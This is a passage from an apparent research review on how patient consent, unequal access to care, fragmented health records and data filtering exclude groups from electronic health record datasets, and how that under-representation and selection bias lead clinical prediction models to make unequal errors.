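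A large Dutch study does not fit this pattern. *Determinants of consent for electronic health information exchange* (Keuper, Hek and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of between 167,000 and 263,000 people a year from 2017 to 2019. It examined consent to share records for care, not research. This consent allows, for instance, a doctor at an out-of-hours service to open the record held by the patient's own general practice. Keuper and colleagues expected people with chronic diseases, lasting symptoms or prescriptions for more types of medicine to consent more often, because they have most to gain from sharing. In all three years these patients consented less often, with odds at least 6% lower than other people's after adjustment for other characteristics. Women and people over 65 were also less likely to have consented.

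Keuper and colleagues suggest that people with long medical histories have more to lose from a data leak. That would fit the patient uncertainty Leimstädtner and colleagues describe, but the records contain no information about patients' worries. They also don't show who refused, because a "no" could mean either that the patient refused or that they had never given an answer. In 2019 the share of patients with recorded consent ranged from 1.1% at one practice to 100% at another, and differences between practices accounted for 56% of the variation. Patients' doubts are unlikely to differ that much between practices, so some practices probably asked nearly everyone and others almost no one.

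Outside medical settings, consent may be unrelated to health. *Consenting to health record linkage* examined a long-running British household survey whose participants were asked for access to their health records. Consent varied with social and demographic characteristics but not with health.

These reversals affect whether the bias can be corrected afterwards. *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research* (Song, 2024) reviews a dispute about this. Rothstein and Shoben (2013) argued that critics exaggerate consent bias and that statistical techniques can deal with it. Their opponents reply that its direction and size vary too much between studies for a general adjustment to work. *A Randomised Controlled Trial of Consent Procedures*, a Dutch trial on the use of leftover tissue, reaches the same conclusion as the opponents. The evidence here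 supports them at least to the extent that a hospital cannot rely on a correction from another study. For example, giving extra weight to sicker patients would improve the New Zealand data but make the Halle data worse.

### Birthplace, language and race

Social differences are more consistent than differences in health. In Geneva, 64.0% of signatories were Swiss, compared with 48.2% of those who did not reply, and signatories more often spoke French and lived in wealthier districts. The hospital offered the form in eleven languages, but the initial letter was in French.

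*From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data* (Lutomski and Manders, 2024) reports on 101,437 new patients at a hospital in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, from 2020 to 2023. The hospital asked patients for consent through an online portal, and staff asked again at registration if a patient had not answered. The hospital recorded refusals separately from non-responses.

| Patients | Consented | Refused | No response |
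|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 8% | 27% |
| Born in the Netherlands | 74% | 8% | 18% |
| Born in Turkey | 48% | 20% | 32% |
| Born in Morocco | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Born in Syria | 44% | 13% | 43% |
| Aged 80 or over | 54% | 6% | 40% |

Patients over 80 were missing from the consenting group almost entirely because they did not respond. Of those who did, about 90% agreed, slightly more than the average for all ages. Among patients born in Morocco who responded, only 64% agreed, so more of them must have objected or misunderstood the question. A reminder or a patient helper might recover many of the older patients, but would do less for people who have already said no. Patients born in Turkey, Morocco or Syria made up 1.6% of those eligible but 1.1% of those who consented. They were therefore under-represented in the strict sense, although the hospital did not know the birthplace of nearly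 18,000 patients, most of whom never responded.

Lutomski and Manders could not tell whether language or attitudes to research explained the gaps. The hospital at first provided information only in Dutch and English. It later translated a summary into other languages, including Turkish and Arabic, but had not yet measured the effect. The study left out emergency patients, children under 16 and people who lacked the mental capacity to decide.

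In the US, findings on race differ depending on whether researchers study what people say they would do or what they actually do. In an online survey of 610 US adults in March 2023, the odds that Black participants would share mental health data with public health organisations were about half those of white participants, and about 0.4 times as high for data on sexual health and fertility. The gap remained after adjustment for age, gender, education and health literacy, so difficulty understanding health information does not seem to explain it. But only 78 participants were Black, and 95% of the whole sample had adequate health literacy, which left little variation to adjust for. *Ethical issues in biomedical research using electronic health records* (Piasecki, Walkiewicz-Żarek and colleagues, 2021) summarises an older telephone survey of 800 US adults, which also found Black, Hispanic and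 Asian respondents less willing to share data than white respondents. Less educated people were also less willing than others, but willingness did not differ by respondents' health.

Yet in Durham, where men made a real decision, Black patients consented about as often as the others. This may be because they were already patients of the hospital that was asking, whereas the survey participants were considering outside organisations they might know nothing about. But the survey found a racial gap even for sharing data with doctors and nurses, so the recipient cannot be the whole explanation. Surveys may also understate reluctance in general, since *Consent for use of personal information for health research* found that its participants were somewhat less concerned about privacy than the public.

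### Where the studies agree, and what they measured

| Source | Consent was for | Sicker patients | Other groups less likely to consent | Information needs or doubts measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Man and colleagues, opt-in studies | Research | Less likely in 2 of 4 studies | Less educated people | No |
| Brütting and colleagues | Research | More likely | Over-80s | No |
| Bosmani and colleagues | Research | More likely, except with dementia or drug abuse | Foreign nationals, people who do not speak French | No |
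| Zheng and colleagues | Research, with a blood sample | Less likely | Older men | No |
| Lutomski and Manders | Research | Not compared | Over-80s, some migrant groups | Briefly, by telephone |
| Keuper and colleagues | Exchange for care | Less likely | Women, over-65s | No |

The oldest patients are the group most consistently under-represented among those who consent. This was true in every study that looked separately at people over 80, in New Zealand, Halle and Nijmegen. Foreign-born patients and those who do not speak the local language are the next most consistently under-represented, though fewer studies recorded this. The evidence on poverty is less clear. In the Dutch exchange study, people in deprived areas were more likely to have consented in two of the three years, and Tazare and colleagues found no clear relationship between opt-outs and the deprivation of the area around a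 practice.

These patterns support the second step in the argument, that exclusions fall more heavily on some groups. They are much weaker evidence for the first step, that unmet information needs and uncertainty cause the exclusions, because the large comparisons rely on hospital and practice records. Those records contain diagnoses and birth dates but not what patients understood when they received the form. Song makes a similar claim, that the complexity of precision medicine, which tailors treatment to a patient's genes and other characteristics, prevents some groups from understanding, trusting and consenting to studies, but that article is a commentary with no new data.

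Only the Nijmegen hospital followed up with patients who had not responded. In early 2020, staff tried to telephone 700 of them but could not reach 320, mostly because there was no number on file. Of the patients they reached, 316 consented and 47 refused, so 87% of those who gave a decision said yes. Most had either missed the question or believed that they had already agreed, which is understandable because the hospital also asks patients about sharing records between doctors and about individual studies. The information they lacked was that they still had a question to answer.

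An earlier check at the same hospital found that about nine in ten patients did not know it might reuse their data. Under the opt-out rule then in force, fewer than 1% withdrew. When the hospital began asking patients directly, 11% of those who answered refused. Lutomski and Manders could not establish whether these patients were better informed than before or had misunderstood the question. If they were better informed, the earlier dataset was more complete partly because patients did not know their data might be reused.

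## How patients are lost from records without refusing

Under its old opt-out rule, the hospital in Nijmegen could reuse almost every record it held. But those records covered only people who had come to the hospital, and contained only what its staff had written down. Removing the consent requirement does not add the missing people or information.

### People who do not reach care

People who never see a doctor are missing from health records without having refused to share their data. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady warn in *Training Data Generation* that data from "patients" represent only people with access to healthcare and come disproportionately from major academic medical centres. Similar gaps exist between countries. In *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science*, Wang, Boyd and colleagues (2025) sorted publications on electronic health records by the region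 they covered. In 2024 the United States accounted for 39.7% of them. Africa has 18.6% of the world's population but accounted for 2.5% of the publications, and South Asia has 24.2% of the population but accounted for 1.8%. These figures count studies, not patients, and they matter for a decision-support system only if it is trained in one region and used in another, as when a hospital in Nairobi buys a system trained in Boston.

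Many people with poor access do reach care, but late or rarely, so their records are thin. A record begins when someone seeks care and grows when a clinician examines, tests or prescribes. People with more medical encounters are therefore more likely to receive a diagnosis, a bias that *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* calls "informed presence". The timing and frequency of entries also carry information, which *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) calls "informative observation". Missing entries are therefore ambiguous. If a record contains no diagnosis of hypertension, the patient may have normal blood pressure, or nobody may have measured it.

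Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured how strongly illness affects the amount of data in a patient's record. For 10,000 patients who received an anaesthetic at Columbia University's hospitals in New York, they counted the days with laboratory results and the days with medication orders in the year before the anaesthetic. To avoid judging patients' health from the same records, they used the anaesthetist's rating, which also drew on examining the patient and talking to relatives. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis and procedure, patients whose disease constantly threatened their lives had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, and nearly seven times as many with medication orders.

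A model can learn from the mere presence of a test in a patient's record, since a doctor who orders a test is often worried about the patient. But some groups see doctors less often for reasons unrelated to health, and the model may treat their sparse records as a sign that they are well. Collecting more records of the same kind does not help. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) points out that models trained on very large collections can still mistake documentation habits for signs of disease. Software that flags statistically unusual records will not catch this problem, because records from a consistently biased process look normal.

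### What patients report and what their records contain

One way to tell good health from poor access to care is to compare medical records with patients' own accounts. In *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, Zink, Luan and Chen (2024) did this for 134,513 volunteers in All of Us, a US government research programme that combines surveys with medical records. Just over half had delayed care or had trouble affording it in the previous year. This low-access group was younger than the rest and more often female, Black or Hispanic.

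For each of 37 conditions, Zink and colleagues calculated the share of people reporting the condition whose records did not include it. This share was significantly higher in the low-access group for 29 conditions. Among people who reported hypertension, the condition was missing from the records of 47% of the low-access group and 41% of the others. For depression, the figures were 64% and 60%.

These differences are small compared with the amount missing in both groups. The records came only from clinics that take part in All of Us, so a diagnosis made elsewhere would not appear. Patients' accounts can also be wrong. Drug use disorder appeared more often in the records than in the survey answers, possibly because of stigma. Still, a difference of a few percentage points affects how likely it is that a patient with no recorded diagnosis would report having the condition. After adjustment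 for age, about 27% of participants with standard access and 32% of those with low access reported hypertension. Together with the share of these reported diagnoses missing from each group's records, this implies that roughly 13% of people with standard access and no hypertension in their record would say they have it, compared with 18% of those with low access.

Zink and colleagues then trained a model on the medical records of 52,046 participants to predict who would receive a first recorded diagnosis of type 2 diabetes within two years. The area under the curve did not differ significantly by access to care. But at the chosen cut-off, the model flagged 66.4% of the later cases among people with standard access, 58.2% among those who had trouble affording care and 57.0% among those who had delayed it.

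The gap is less certain than the published margins of error imply. Only about 0.6% of participants received the diagnosis, roughly 140 people in the standard group and 130 among those who had delayed care. With so few cases, each percentage should have a margin of about eight points either way, but the published margins are under one point. Age may also explain part of the gap. People with standard access averaged 58 years old and those who had delayed care averaged 45, and a model that includes age will tend to flag more people in an older group. A difference in detection can arise even if the model treats people with the same risk alike, as in the invented example of groups A and B.

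Adding patients' self-reported conditions to the model raised detection among people who had trouble affording care from 58.2% to 69.4%, and the gaps between the groups shrank greatly or disappeared. Adding data on who had standard access brought only a small improvement, and only for people who had delayed care. This suggests that the model lacked medical facts that these patients could have supplied themselves. But the survey included type 2 diabetes, and if the model used that answer, some of the additional people it detected already knew they had diabetes, but their records did not yet show it.

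All the participants had volunteered for a research programme and agreed to link their records, so the people with the worst access to care are probably missing from the study. Zink and colleagues note that most clinics do not have self-reported histories of this kind.

### Care split between providers

A patient can see doctors regularly and still have an incomplete record at any one hospital. In the United States, hospitals and clinics often keep separate records, and researchers can see how much is missing only by comparing them with insurance claims. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, made this comparison for adults in Florida covered by Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes. For each patient, they averaged the share of outpatient visits and the share of hospital admissions that appeared in a research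 network's records. A patient with three of ten visits and neither of two admissions in the records would score 15%. The average score was 20%, even though the team left out patients who scored zero. Among privately insured patients in Louisiana, it was 31%.

Missing visits make patients look healthier than they are. Lee and colleagues calculated each patient's score on the Charlson index, which adds up points for serious illnesses, from the network's records alone and then with insurance claims added. The records alone understated the score by an average of 2.24 points for patients with less than 10% of their care in those records, and by 0.34 points for patients with at least 80%.

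Lee and colleagues judged a record complete enough for research if it captured at least 30% of the patient's care. They found that 17% of Hispanic patients in Florida had records that met this threshold, compared with 25% of white and 28% of Black patients. In Louisiana, Hispanic patients were the most likely to have records that met it. The group with the least complete records seems to depend on the place, the insurance and where people get their care. Insurance claims do not record care that uninsured patients pay for themselves, so these comparisons miss some of the people with the greatest difficulties.

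In *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*, Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023) examined how care split between providers affects predictions. They studied patients aged 65 or over in two Massachusetts hospital networks who had heart or circulatory conditions or took related medication, and used an algorithm to separate the fifth with the most complete records from the rest. Among the rest, the first network's records contained only 8,801 of the 33,751 heart attacks and strokes found when records and insurance claims were combined.

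Kar and colleagues first tested the model trained on the incomplete records against outcomes in records of the same kind. It appeared to predict heart attacks and strokes reasonably well, with an area under the curve of 0.750. When they added the events found in claims, the figure fell to 0.659. The figure for the model trained on the more complete records fell only from 0.835 to 0.802. A hospital that tests a model on its own records may therefore overestimate the model's performance most for the patients whose care is most scattered.

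The two groups of patients may also differ in ways that make outcomes harder to predict in one of them. Deaths were much better recorded than strokes, with about 80% captured even in the incomplete records, yet the model for patients with incomplete records predicted deaths less well (0.743 against 0.849). Missing outcomes alone are unlikely to explain that gap, but missing diagnoses in the model's inputs could.

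### Tests never ordered and symptoms never written down

Even a patient who gets all their care at one hospital will have no result for a test that nobody ordered. Chang and Sjoding (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, explain that developers often label patients without a test result as not having the condition. If clinicians test some groups less than others at the same level of risk, more of the sick patients in those groups will be labelled as healthy in the training data.

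Suppose that 100 people in each of two groups of 1,000 have an infection, and that doctors test a random 80% of one group and 50% of the other. A perfect test would find about 80 infections in the first group and 50 in the second, so a developer who counts untested patients as healthy would estimate the second group's risk at 5% instead of 10%. This error is a form of label bias, in which the outcome a model learns to predict is systematically wrong for some groups. In practice, doctors test the patients they suspect are ill, which reduces the error unless they are slower to suspect illness in one group.

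Clinicians' notes sometimes distinguish "not examined" from "examined and normal", but converting the notes into structured data can erase the difference. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (2026), which studies diagnostic software tested on published cases, calls this "clinical state erasure".

Symptoms can go missing from records in the same way. Zink and colleagues cite a study of primary care in which clinicians' notes often omitted problems that patients had raised. A patient who shares no language with the doctor may be unable to raise the problem. Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, suggest that language proficiency, like sex and race, may affect whether a patient is tested, which could then bias a model. Even if the German hospitals no longer needed consent, the language barrier could still leave gaps in the records of the emergency patients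 whom nurses could not ask in a language they understood.

Some patients describe a symptom clearly, but the clinician attributes it to something else. Transgender patients call this "trans broken arm syndrome" when a clinician blames an unrelated complaint on their transgender identity. *Unveiling health disparities*, a comparison of diagnoses in transgender patients and matched controls, suggests this as a possible reason why irritable bowel syndrome was less common than expected among the transgender patients. It also warns of the opposite error, because transgender patients may see doctors more often, for example for gender-affirming care, and so be diagnosed with conditions that go unnoticed in people who rarely see a doctor.

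When a clinician attributes a symptom to the wrong cause, the patient's record can contain a misleading entry as well as lack the correct one. *Bias by Design?* (Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés, 2025) cites research in which women in pain received fewer opioids than men but more antidepressants and more referrals to mental health services. A model trained on such records could learn to associate a woman's pain with a psychiatric problem.

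Patients may also have good reason to keep silent. *Health Outcomes in Women Victims of Intimate Partner Violence*, which draws on 20 years of records from a Portuguese hospital and its primary care centres, probably understates how common such violence is. Victims struggle to disclose it, and clinicians usually do not record cases they only suspect. To find more cases, the researchers searched clinicians' free text for relevant words as well as checking diagnostic codes. A model that uses only the codes would miss any case recorded only in the text.

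### Records dropped for missing values

Researchers often remove patients whose records seem too incomplete to be useful. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* describes a trade-off in which including more patients means accepting poorer information about them. A missing diagnosis may only mean that the patient received care elsewhere, so leaving them out can seem safer than assuming they are healthy.

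Filters that keep only patients with complete records favour sicker patients. Rusanov and colleagues found that 25.2% of the anaesthesia patients they studied had no laboratory result in the previous year and 54.3% had no medication order. A rule that required both would exclude more than half of these patients, and the healthiest would be the most likely to be excluded. A model's training data would then include few healthy people, although a hospital might use the model for all its patients.

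Filtering health records can also remove patients with poor access to care. In *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) applied 19 filters, one at a time, to four datasets covering about 12 million patients. Two of the datasets, from Columbia and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, had a waiver of consent, so patients were not asked for permission. Requiring at least one recorded medication still removed about two-thirds of the patients at each, and requiring six years of observation removed 82% at Cedars-Sinai.

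Black patients at Cedars-Sinai lost significantly more records than white patients under 16 of the 19 filters. At Columbia, American Indian and Alaska Native patients lost the most records under nearly every filter, followed by Black patients. The pattern was less clear for ethnicity, since non-Hispanic patients at Columbia lost more records than Hispanic patients under 10 of the 19 filters. With millions of records, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so these counts show how widespread the losses are but not how large.

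Patients whose race was unknown were the most likely to be filtered out at both centres. They made up 36% of patients at Cedars-Sinai and 60% at Columbia, and the racial comparisons leave them out. Acitores Cortina and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the size of each group before and after filtering, which would at least show the losses among patients whose race is known.

Better filters can introduce their own bias. Lee and colleagues trained a model to identify patients with sufficiently complete records when no insurance claims are available for comparison. Among patients whose records were complete enough, the model wrongly rejected 60% of Hispanic patients and 35% of white patients. An adjustment removed the disadvantage to Hispanic patients by lowering their rate to 46% and raising the rate for white patients to 50%.

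Some patients filtered out for missing information have it elsewhere in their charts. When reviewers read patients' charts for *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling*, they found substitutes for some of the missing values. Chart review is slow, and the team could do it for only a small subset of patients. Other charts may not contain the missing information at all. In *From Manual Search to Artificial Intelligence*, 29.7% of one set of patients had a diagnosis but no recorded prescription for it. Without outside prescribing data, the researchers could not tell whether these patients had gone untreated or their doctors had failed to record the treatment.

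### Small groups merged or hidden

When a dataset merges several groups into one category, a patient's record can remain while the group they belong to is no longer identifiable. For UK Biobank, a British research collection of about 500,000 volunteers, Acitores Cortina and colleagues followed government guidance and combined Bangladeshi, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani participants, among others, into one Asian group of 11,472. More than half were Indian. If a model worked badly only for Bangladeshi patients, its average performance across the whole Asian group might barely drop.

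Privacy rules can have the same effect. People in small groups are the easiest to identify, so there is good reason to obscure their details. According to *Associations between healthcare utilization and access and diabetic retinopathy complications*, All of Us suppresses codes that carry a high risk of identifying someone and broadens categories such as age and sex at birth. A model may still learn from the remaining data on these patients, but researchers who see only the broader category cannot check how well the model works for them.

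### Collection failures in a Spanish project

Collecting new data for the purpose can avoid some of these problems, but only if it is well planned. AI4HealthyAging, a national research project in Spain, aimed to develop AI for diseases of old age, including Parkinson's disease, hearing loss, heart disease and several cancers. Arias-Duart and colleagues, whose task was to look for bias in the project's data, interviewed people involved, examined limited information about the datasets and recommended measures that could have reduced the problems they found.

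| Where | Problem | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Across the project | Healthy comparison groups were younger than the patients | Entry criteria that allow suitable comparison groups |
| Across the project | Some study procedures were too long for participants | Early advice from people who have run similar studies |
| Hearing loss | Job categories left out homemakers | A review of categories by people from several disciplines |
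| Hearing loss | Most implants came from one manufacturer | Planning around the equipment in use where the model will run |
| Alzheimer's disease | Women were two to four years younger than men in each group | Possibly a benchmark that covers combinations such as age and sex |
| Across the project | Most participants lived in cities | Nothing specific |
| One study | All the data came from a private hospital | Nothing specific |

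The age gap arose because healthy young volunteers are easier to find than healthy old ones. A model trained on such data could score well by recognising signs of age instead of disease, and then raise false alarms for healthy people in their eighties. The missing job category was a simpler mistake. After the hearing-loss team added homemakers to the list, 35% of the women and none of the men fell into that category. The original list would have misdescribed those women's occupations, which matter in that study because noisy work damages hearing.

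Arias-Duart and colleagues do not report whether any of these flaws made a model less accurate, so their examples show how bias can enter the data but not how much harm it does. The two problems without a specific remedy are also the hardest to fix within a single hospital. Most participants lived in cities because the hospitals were there, and the private hospital's patients were probably wealthier or better insured than average. To include rural or poorer patients, the project would have needed to recruit at other hospitals or make travel easier, because changing the consent form would not have brought them in.

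## How missing patients lead to unequal errors

Patients can drop out of a training set at several stages, and the losses compound. Suppose a hospital has 8,000 eligible patients in group A and 2,000 in group B. It obtains consent from 56% of group A and 20% of group B. Its researchers then discard incomplete records, keeping 80% of the consenting patients in group A but only 50% in group B.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Group B's share |
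|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| After consent | 4,480 | 400 | 8.2% |
| After the completeness filter | 3,584 | 200 | 5.3% |

These numbers are invented, and their gap in consent is wider than the one between Dutch-born and Syrian-born patients in Nijmegen. The two steps together remove 90% of group B and 55% of group A.

### A smaller share means less influence on the model

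To train a model, an algorithm adjusts it until its predictions for the training patients are, on average, as close as possible to what happened to them. The loss is a number that measures how far off a prediction is. With two groups, the average that the algorithm minimises is:

average loss = (A's share of the data × A's average loss) + (B's share of the data × B's average loss)

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of sum for a model's loss across a whole population, with each group weighted by its share of the population. In training, the weights are shares of the dataset. Group B will make up 20% of the patients on whom the invented hospital uses the model, but it has a weight of only 5.3% in training. The algorithm will therefore reduce group A's average loss by 1 even if this raises group B's by almost 18. If the dataset included all the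 eligible patients, it would do so only if group B's average loss rose by no more than 4.

Many algorithms minimize the average loss in small steps, each changing the model in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring for students learning English, points out that each group's contribution to a step is proportional to its share of the data. The majority therefore largely determines the direction.

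This matters when one model cannot fit both groups. Suppose that 10% of patients with fast breathing deteriorate in group A and 30% in group B, that fast breathing is equally common in both, and that the model cannot tell the groups apart. It then has to give everyone with fast breathing the same risk estimate. The estimate that minimises squared error is the average risk among these patients in the training data, which is 14% if group B makes up 20% of the data and 11% if it makes up 5.3%. Both estimates are far too low for group B, so restoring its share to 20% would help only a little, and collecting more records with the same mix of patients would not help at all.

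A model that can distinguish the groups can learn a separate risk for group B, but only from 200 patients.

### A smaller number makes predictions less reliable

If 20 of those 200 patients had fast breathing, one would expect about six to deteriorate. With so few patients in the data, the number could easily be three or nine by chance, and the model would then learn a risk of 15% or 45% instead of 30%.

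Rolf and colleagues propose a general relation between the number of patients and a group's loss:

group's loss ≈ σ² / (group's patients)^*p* + τ² / (all patients)^*q* + δ

The first term shrinks as the dataset includes more patients from the group, and the second shrinks as it includes more patients from any group. The constants σ and τ set the size of each effect, while *p* and *q* determine how quickly extra patients reduce the loss. The last term, δ, is the loss that remains however many patients the dataset includes.

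A simple case shows why both numbers can matter. Suppose each symptom raises risk by the same amount in both groups, but the groups start from different baselines. The model can learn the effects of symptoms from all patients, but group B's baseline only from group B. Rolf and colleagues show that in a linear model of this type, the extra error from estimating the baseline is inversely proportional to the number of patients in the group.

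The lowest error any model could reach with the available information can also differ between groups. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) calls this unavoidable error "noise" and separates differences in noise from differences that may come from small samples. Reducing a gap in noise may require measuring something new about the patients. For instance, if one group's records lack diagnoses made at other hospitals, collecting thousands more records with the same omissions would not reduce the noise.

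For the invented hospital, we assume that only data from a group's own patients reduces the error for that group, and that this error exceeds the floor by 2/√*n*, where *n* is the group's number of patients. The constant 2 and the square root are illustrative.

| Training data | Group A: patients | Group A: excess error | Group B: patients | Group B: excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible patients | 8,000 | 0.022 | 2,000 | 0.045 |
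| After consent and filtering | 3,584 | 0.033 | 200 | 0.141 |
| Same total, with group B at 20% | 3,027 | 0.036 | 757 | 0.073 |

After consent and filtering, group B's excess error rises from 0.045 to 0.141, about four times group A's. If both groups had lost the same proportion of patients, the smaller dataset would still have raised group B's excess error to 0.073. The rest of the increase comes from the uneven losses.

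Replacing 557 patients from group A with 557 from group B would almost halve group B's excess error and raise group A's by only 0.003, because extra patients reduce error most in groups that have few. Rolf and colleagues prove that if groups differ only in size, this effect makes the average error across the whole population lowest when the smallest groups have a larger share of the dataset than of the population. In this example, the average error would be lowest if group B made up about 28% of the dataset.

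Even with all 10,000 patients, group B's excess error is twice group A's. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) similarly argues that when a group forms 5% of the population, even a perfectly representative sample will probably produce a model that is less robust for that group. Conversely, a group can be badly under-represented and still have enough patients. If the hospital belonged to a network ten times its size with the same loss rates, group B's share would still be 5.3%, but its 2,000 patients would bring its excess error down to 0.045.

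The assumption that group A's records are useless for group B is the worst case. If they were as useful as group B's own, all 3,784 patients would count and both groups would have an excess error of 0.033. Group B's excess error could therefore be between 0.033 and 0.141, depending on how medically similar the groups are.

Rolf and colleagues fitted their relation to several real datasets, including one of skin lesion images that a model had to classify as benign or malignant. For patients aged 55 or over, the number of images from their own age group accounted for nearly all the change in performance. For younger patients, performance also improved with the total number of images. The fitted values imply that cutting the older patients' images from 4,000 to 200 would lower the area under the curve for them from about 0.93 to 0.87. This drop is meaningful but smaller than the square-root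 rule would predict. The shortfall from a perfect score of 1 would grow by a factor of 1.8, compared with 4.5 under the rule.

Rolf and colleagues warn that these fitted values are only a rough guide, because quite different values can fit the same data. In a test with book reviews, they drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 and used each to estimate the best share for one type of book in a dataset of 40,000. The estimates ranged from almost nothing to 82%, so a hospital could not use the relation to calculate how many missing patients to recruit.

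The damage may also occur mostly when nearly all of a group's data is missing. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) describes a simulation that randomly deleted a growing share of a minority's training examples and then trained a model with a fairness correction. With 99% of the examples deleted, the model agreed with the best possible classifier on an average of 69% of the minority's test cases, compared with more than 90% after smaller deletions.

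### When the missing patients are the sicker ones

The studies of consent give reason to doubt the assumption made so far, that the patients from group B who remain in the data are a random selection of the group. In New Zealand, for example, patients whose breast cancer had spread were much less likely to be in the registry.

Suppose that 600 of group B's 2,000 patients have the outcome the model is meant to predict. If 60 of those 600 consent, along with 340 of the other 1,400, the dataset again includes 400 patients from group B, but only 15% of them have the outcome, compared with 30% of the whole group.

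Giving group B more weight in training does not correct this error. If every patient in group B counts five times, the group becomes equivalent to 2,000 patients, of whom 300 have the outcome, which is still 15%. Recruiting more patients in the same way does not help either, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

The error also affects predictions for individual patients. If consent in group B depends only on the outcome, a patient there whose true risk is 50% will receive a predicted risk of about 29%, assuming the model learns group B's risks accurately from the patients who consented. If the hospital raises an alarm when predicted risk exceeds 30%, patients in group B need a true risk of about 51% to trigger it. In group A, if consent is unrelated to the outcome, a true risk just above 30% is enough. Staff could therefore respond differently to two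 equally ill patients.

Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem. The model still ranks patients within group B in the right order, so the group's area under the curve does not change. Its calibration (how closely predicted risks match the frequency of the outcome) also looks good if the developers test it on other patients who consented, because the outcome is again rarer among them than in the whole group.

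*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) analyses this type of selection mathematically, using examples such as hiring and lending. It shows that a model that gives only yes-or-no answers can fail abruptly. For example, 900 patients in group B might have the warning signs of a disease, and 600 of them might have the disease itself. If all 300 healthy patients enter the dataset but only 200 of the sick ones do, a model makes the fewest errors on those data by answering "no disease" for everyone in group B who has the signs, although most of them are actually sick.

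A correction has to give more weight to the patients in group B who have the outcome than to those who don't. In the consent example, each of the 60 would have to count as 10 patients and each of the 340 as about 4. To calculate those weights, the hospital needs to know that 600 patients in the group have the outcome, but the dataset does not contain that number. Blum and Stangl avoid needing it by assuming that the true rate is the same in both groups and using group A's rate as a guide. This assumption is risky in medicine. If group A's true rate were 20%, the correction would raise group B's rate from 15% to only 20%.

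The distortion in the invented example is also larger than the one in Durham, where the men who signed had a prostate cancer rate only five percentage points below the true rate. Distortion can also go in the other direction. In Halle, the patients who consented had more chronic illness than the others, so a model trained on their records might overestimate risk and raise too many alarms.

### When selection leaves the predictions intact

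Patients cannot base their decision to consent on a future event such as a deterioration on the ward. A link between consent and the outcome therefore usually comes from a factor that affects both, such as age or frailty. The harm depends on whether the model takes that factor into account.

Suppose people over 80 consent less often, but those who do are medically similar to those who do not. A model that includes age will then learn the right risk for people over 80, though less precisely because there are fewer of them in the data. If instead the people who do not consent are the frail ones, and the records do not describe frailty, the model will learn the risks of the fitter people and apply them to everyone over 80.

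In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) formally assume that patients inside and outside the dataset who are alike in every characteristic that affects selection do not differ systematically in their other features or outcomes. Developers can correct for those characteristics if they know all of them, but in practice they seldom know them all.

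Liu and colleagues simulated a dataset that favoured some of the 255,612 participants in All of Us, based on characteristics such as income and insurance. They trained models on the favoured participants and estimated how well the models would work for all participants, adjusting for only some of the characteristics behind the selection. The estimates were too optimistic in 18% of these tests and in 71% of tests on wholly artificial data. The errors in the All of Us tests were small on average. For these tests, Liu and colleagues chose prediction tasks in which selection clearly mattered, and the "whole population" consisted of volunteers.

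### When the patients are present but the outcome is wrong

Label bias can produce the same 15% even when no patients are missing from the dataset. Suppose the dataset includes all 2,000 patients in group B, and 600 of them have the disease, but doctors have diagnosed only half of those 600. The records then show 300 cases, or 15%. The recorded outcome can also be a poor substitute for illness, as in an American risk algorithm that predicted patients' costs rather than illness.

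The recorded rate is the same whether sick patients are missing from the data or included with the wrong label, but the remedies differ. Recruiting the missing patients would correct the rate. If the problem is wrong labels, recruiting more patients from the same clinics adds more of them.

The two errors can also offset each other, so that the recorded rate of the outcome looks correct. Blum and Stangl give an example in which a quarter of group B has the outcome. In a group of 2,000, that is 500 patients with the outcome and 1,500 without. All 500 enter the dataset, but half of them are wrongly labelled as not having the outcome. Only a third of the 1,500 enter. The dataset then contains 1,000 patients, 250 of whom are recorded as having the outcome, which matches the true rate of 25%. A developer who compared the recorded rate with a reliable national statistic would find nothing wrong,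 even though half of the group's sick patients would count as healthy in training.

### When under-representation does little harm

Removing most of a group's patients from the training data can have little effect on predictions for that group if features relate to the outcome in the same way in every group, the model can capture that relation, and the labels are sound. Under these conditions, the term that depends on the group's own size disappears from the formula proposed by Rolf and colleagues. Blum and Stangl likewise observe that if the best classifier for group A also suits group B, developers can train on group A alone and ignore the biased data from group B.

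This may help explain why eCARTv5 worked well for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients despite their small number in its training data. If a given combination of breathing rate and blood pressure signals about the same danger in everyone, a model can learn that pattern from other patients. Features that reflect access to care, such as a year without laboratory tests, are less likely to mean the same thing in everyone, so a model must learn them from the under-represented patients' own records.

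In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested how much a group's share of the training data matters in models for chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. They trained each model on a random sample of the data, then trained it further on datasets of a fixed size in which a chosen group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. The X-ray model worked equally well for old patients whether or not the second stage included any. But the skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the second stage left that source out.

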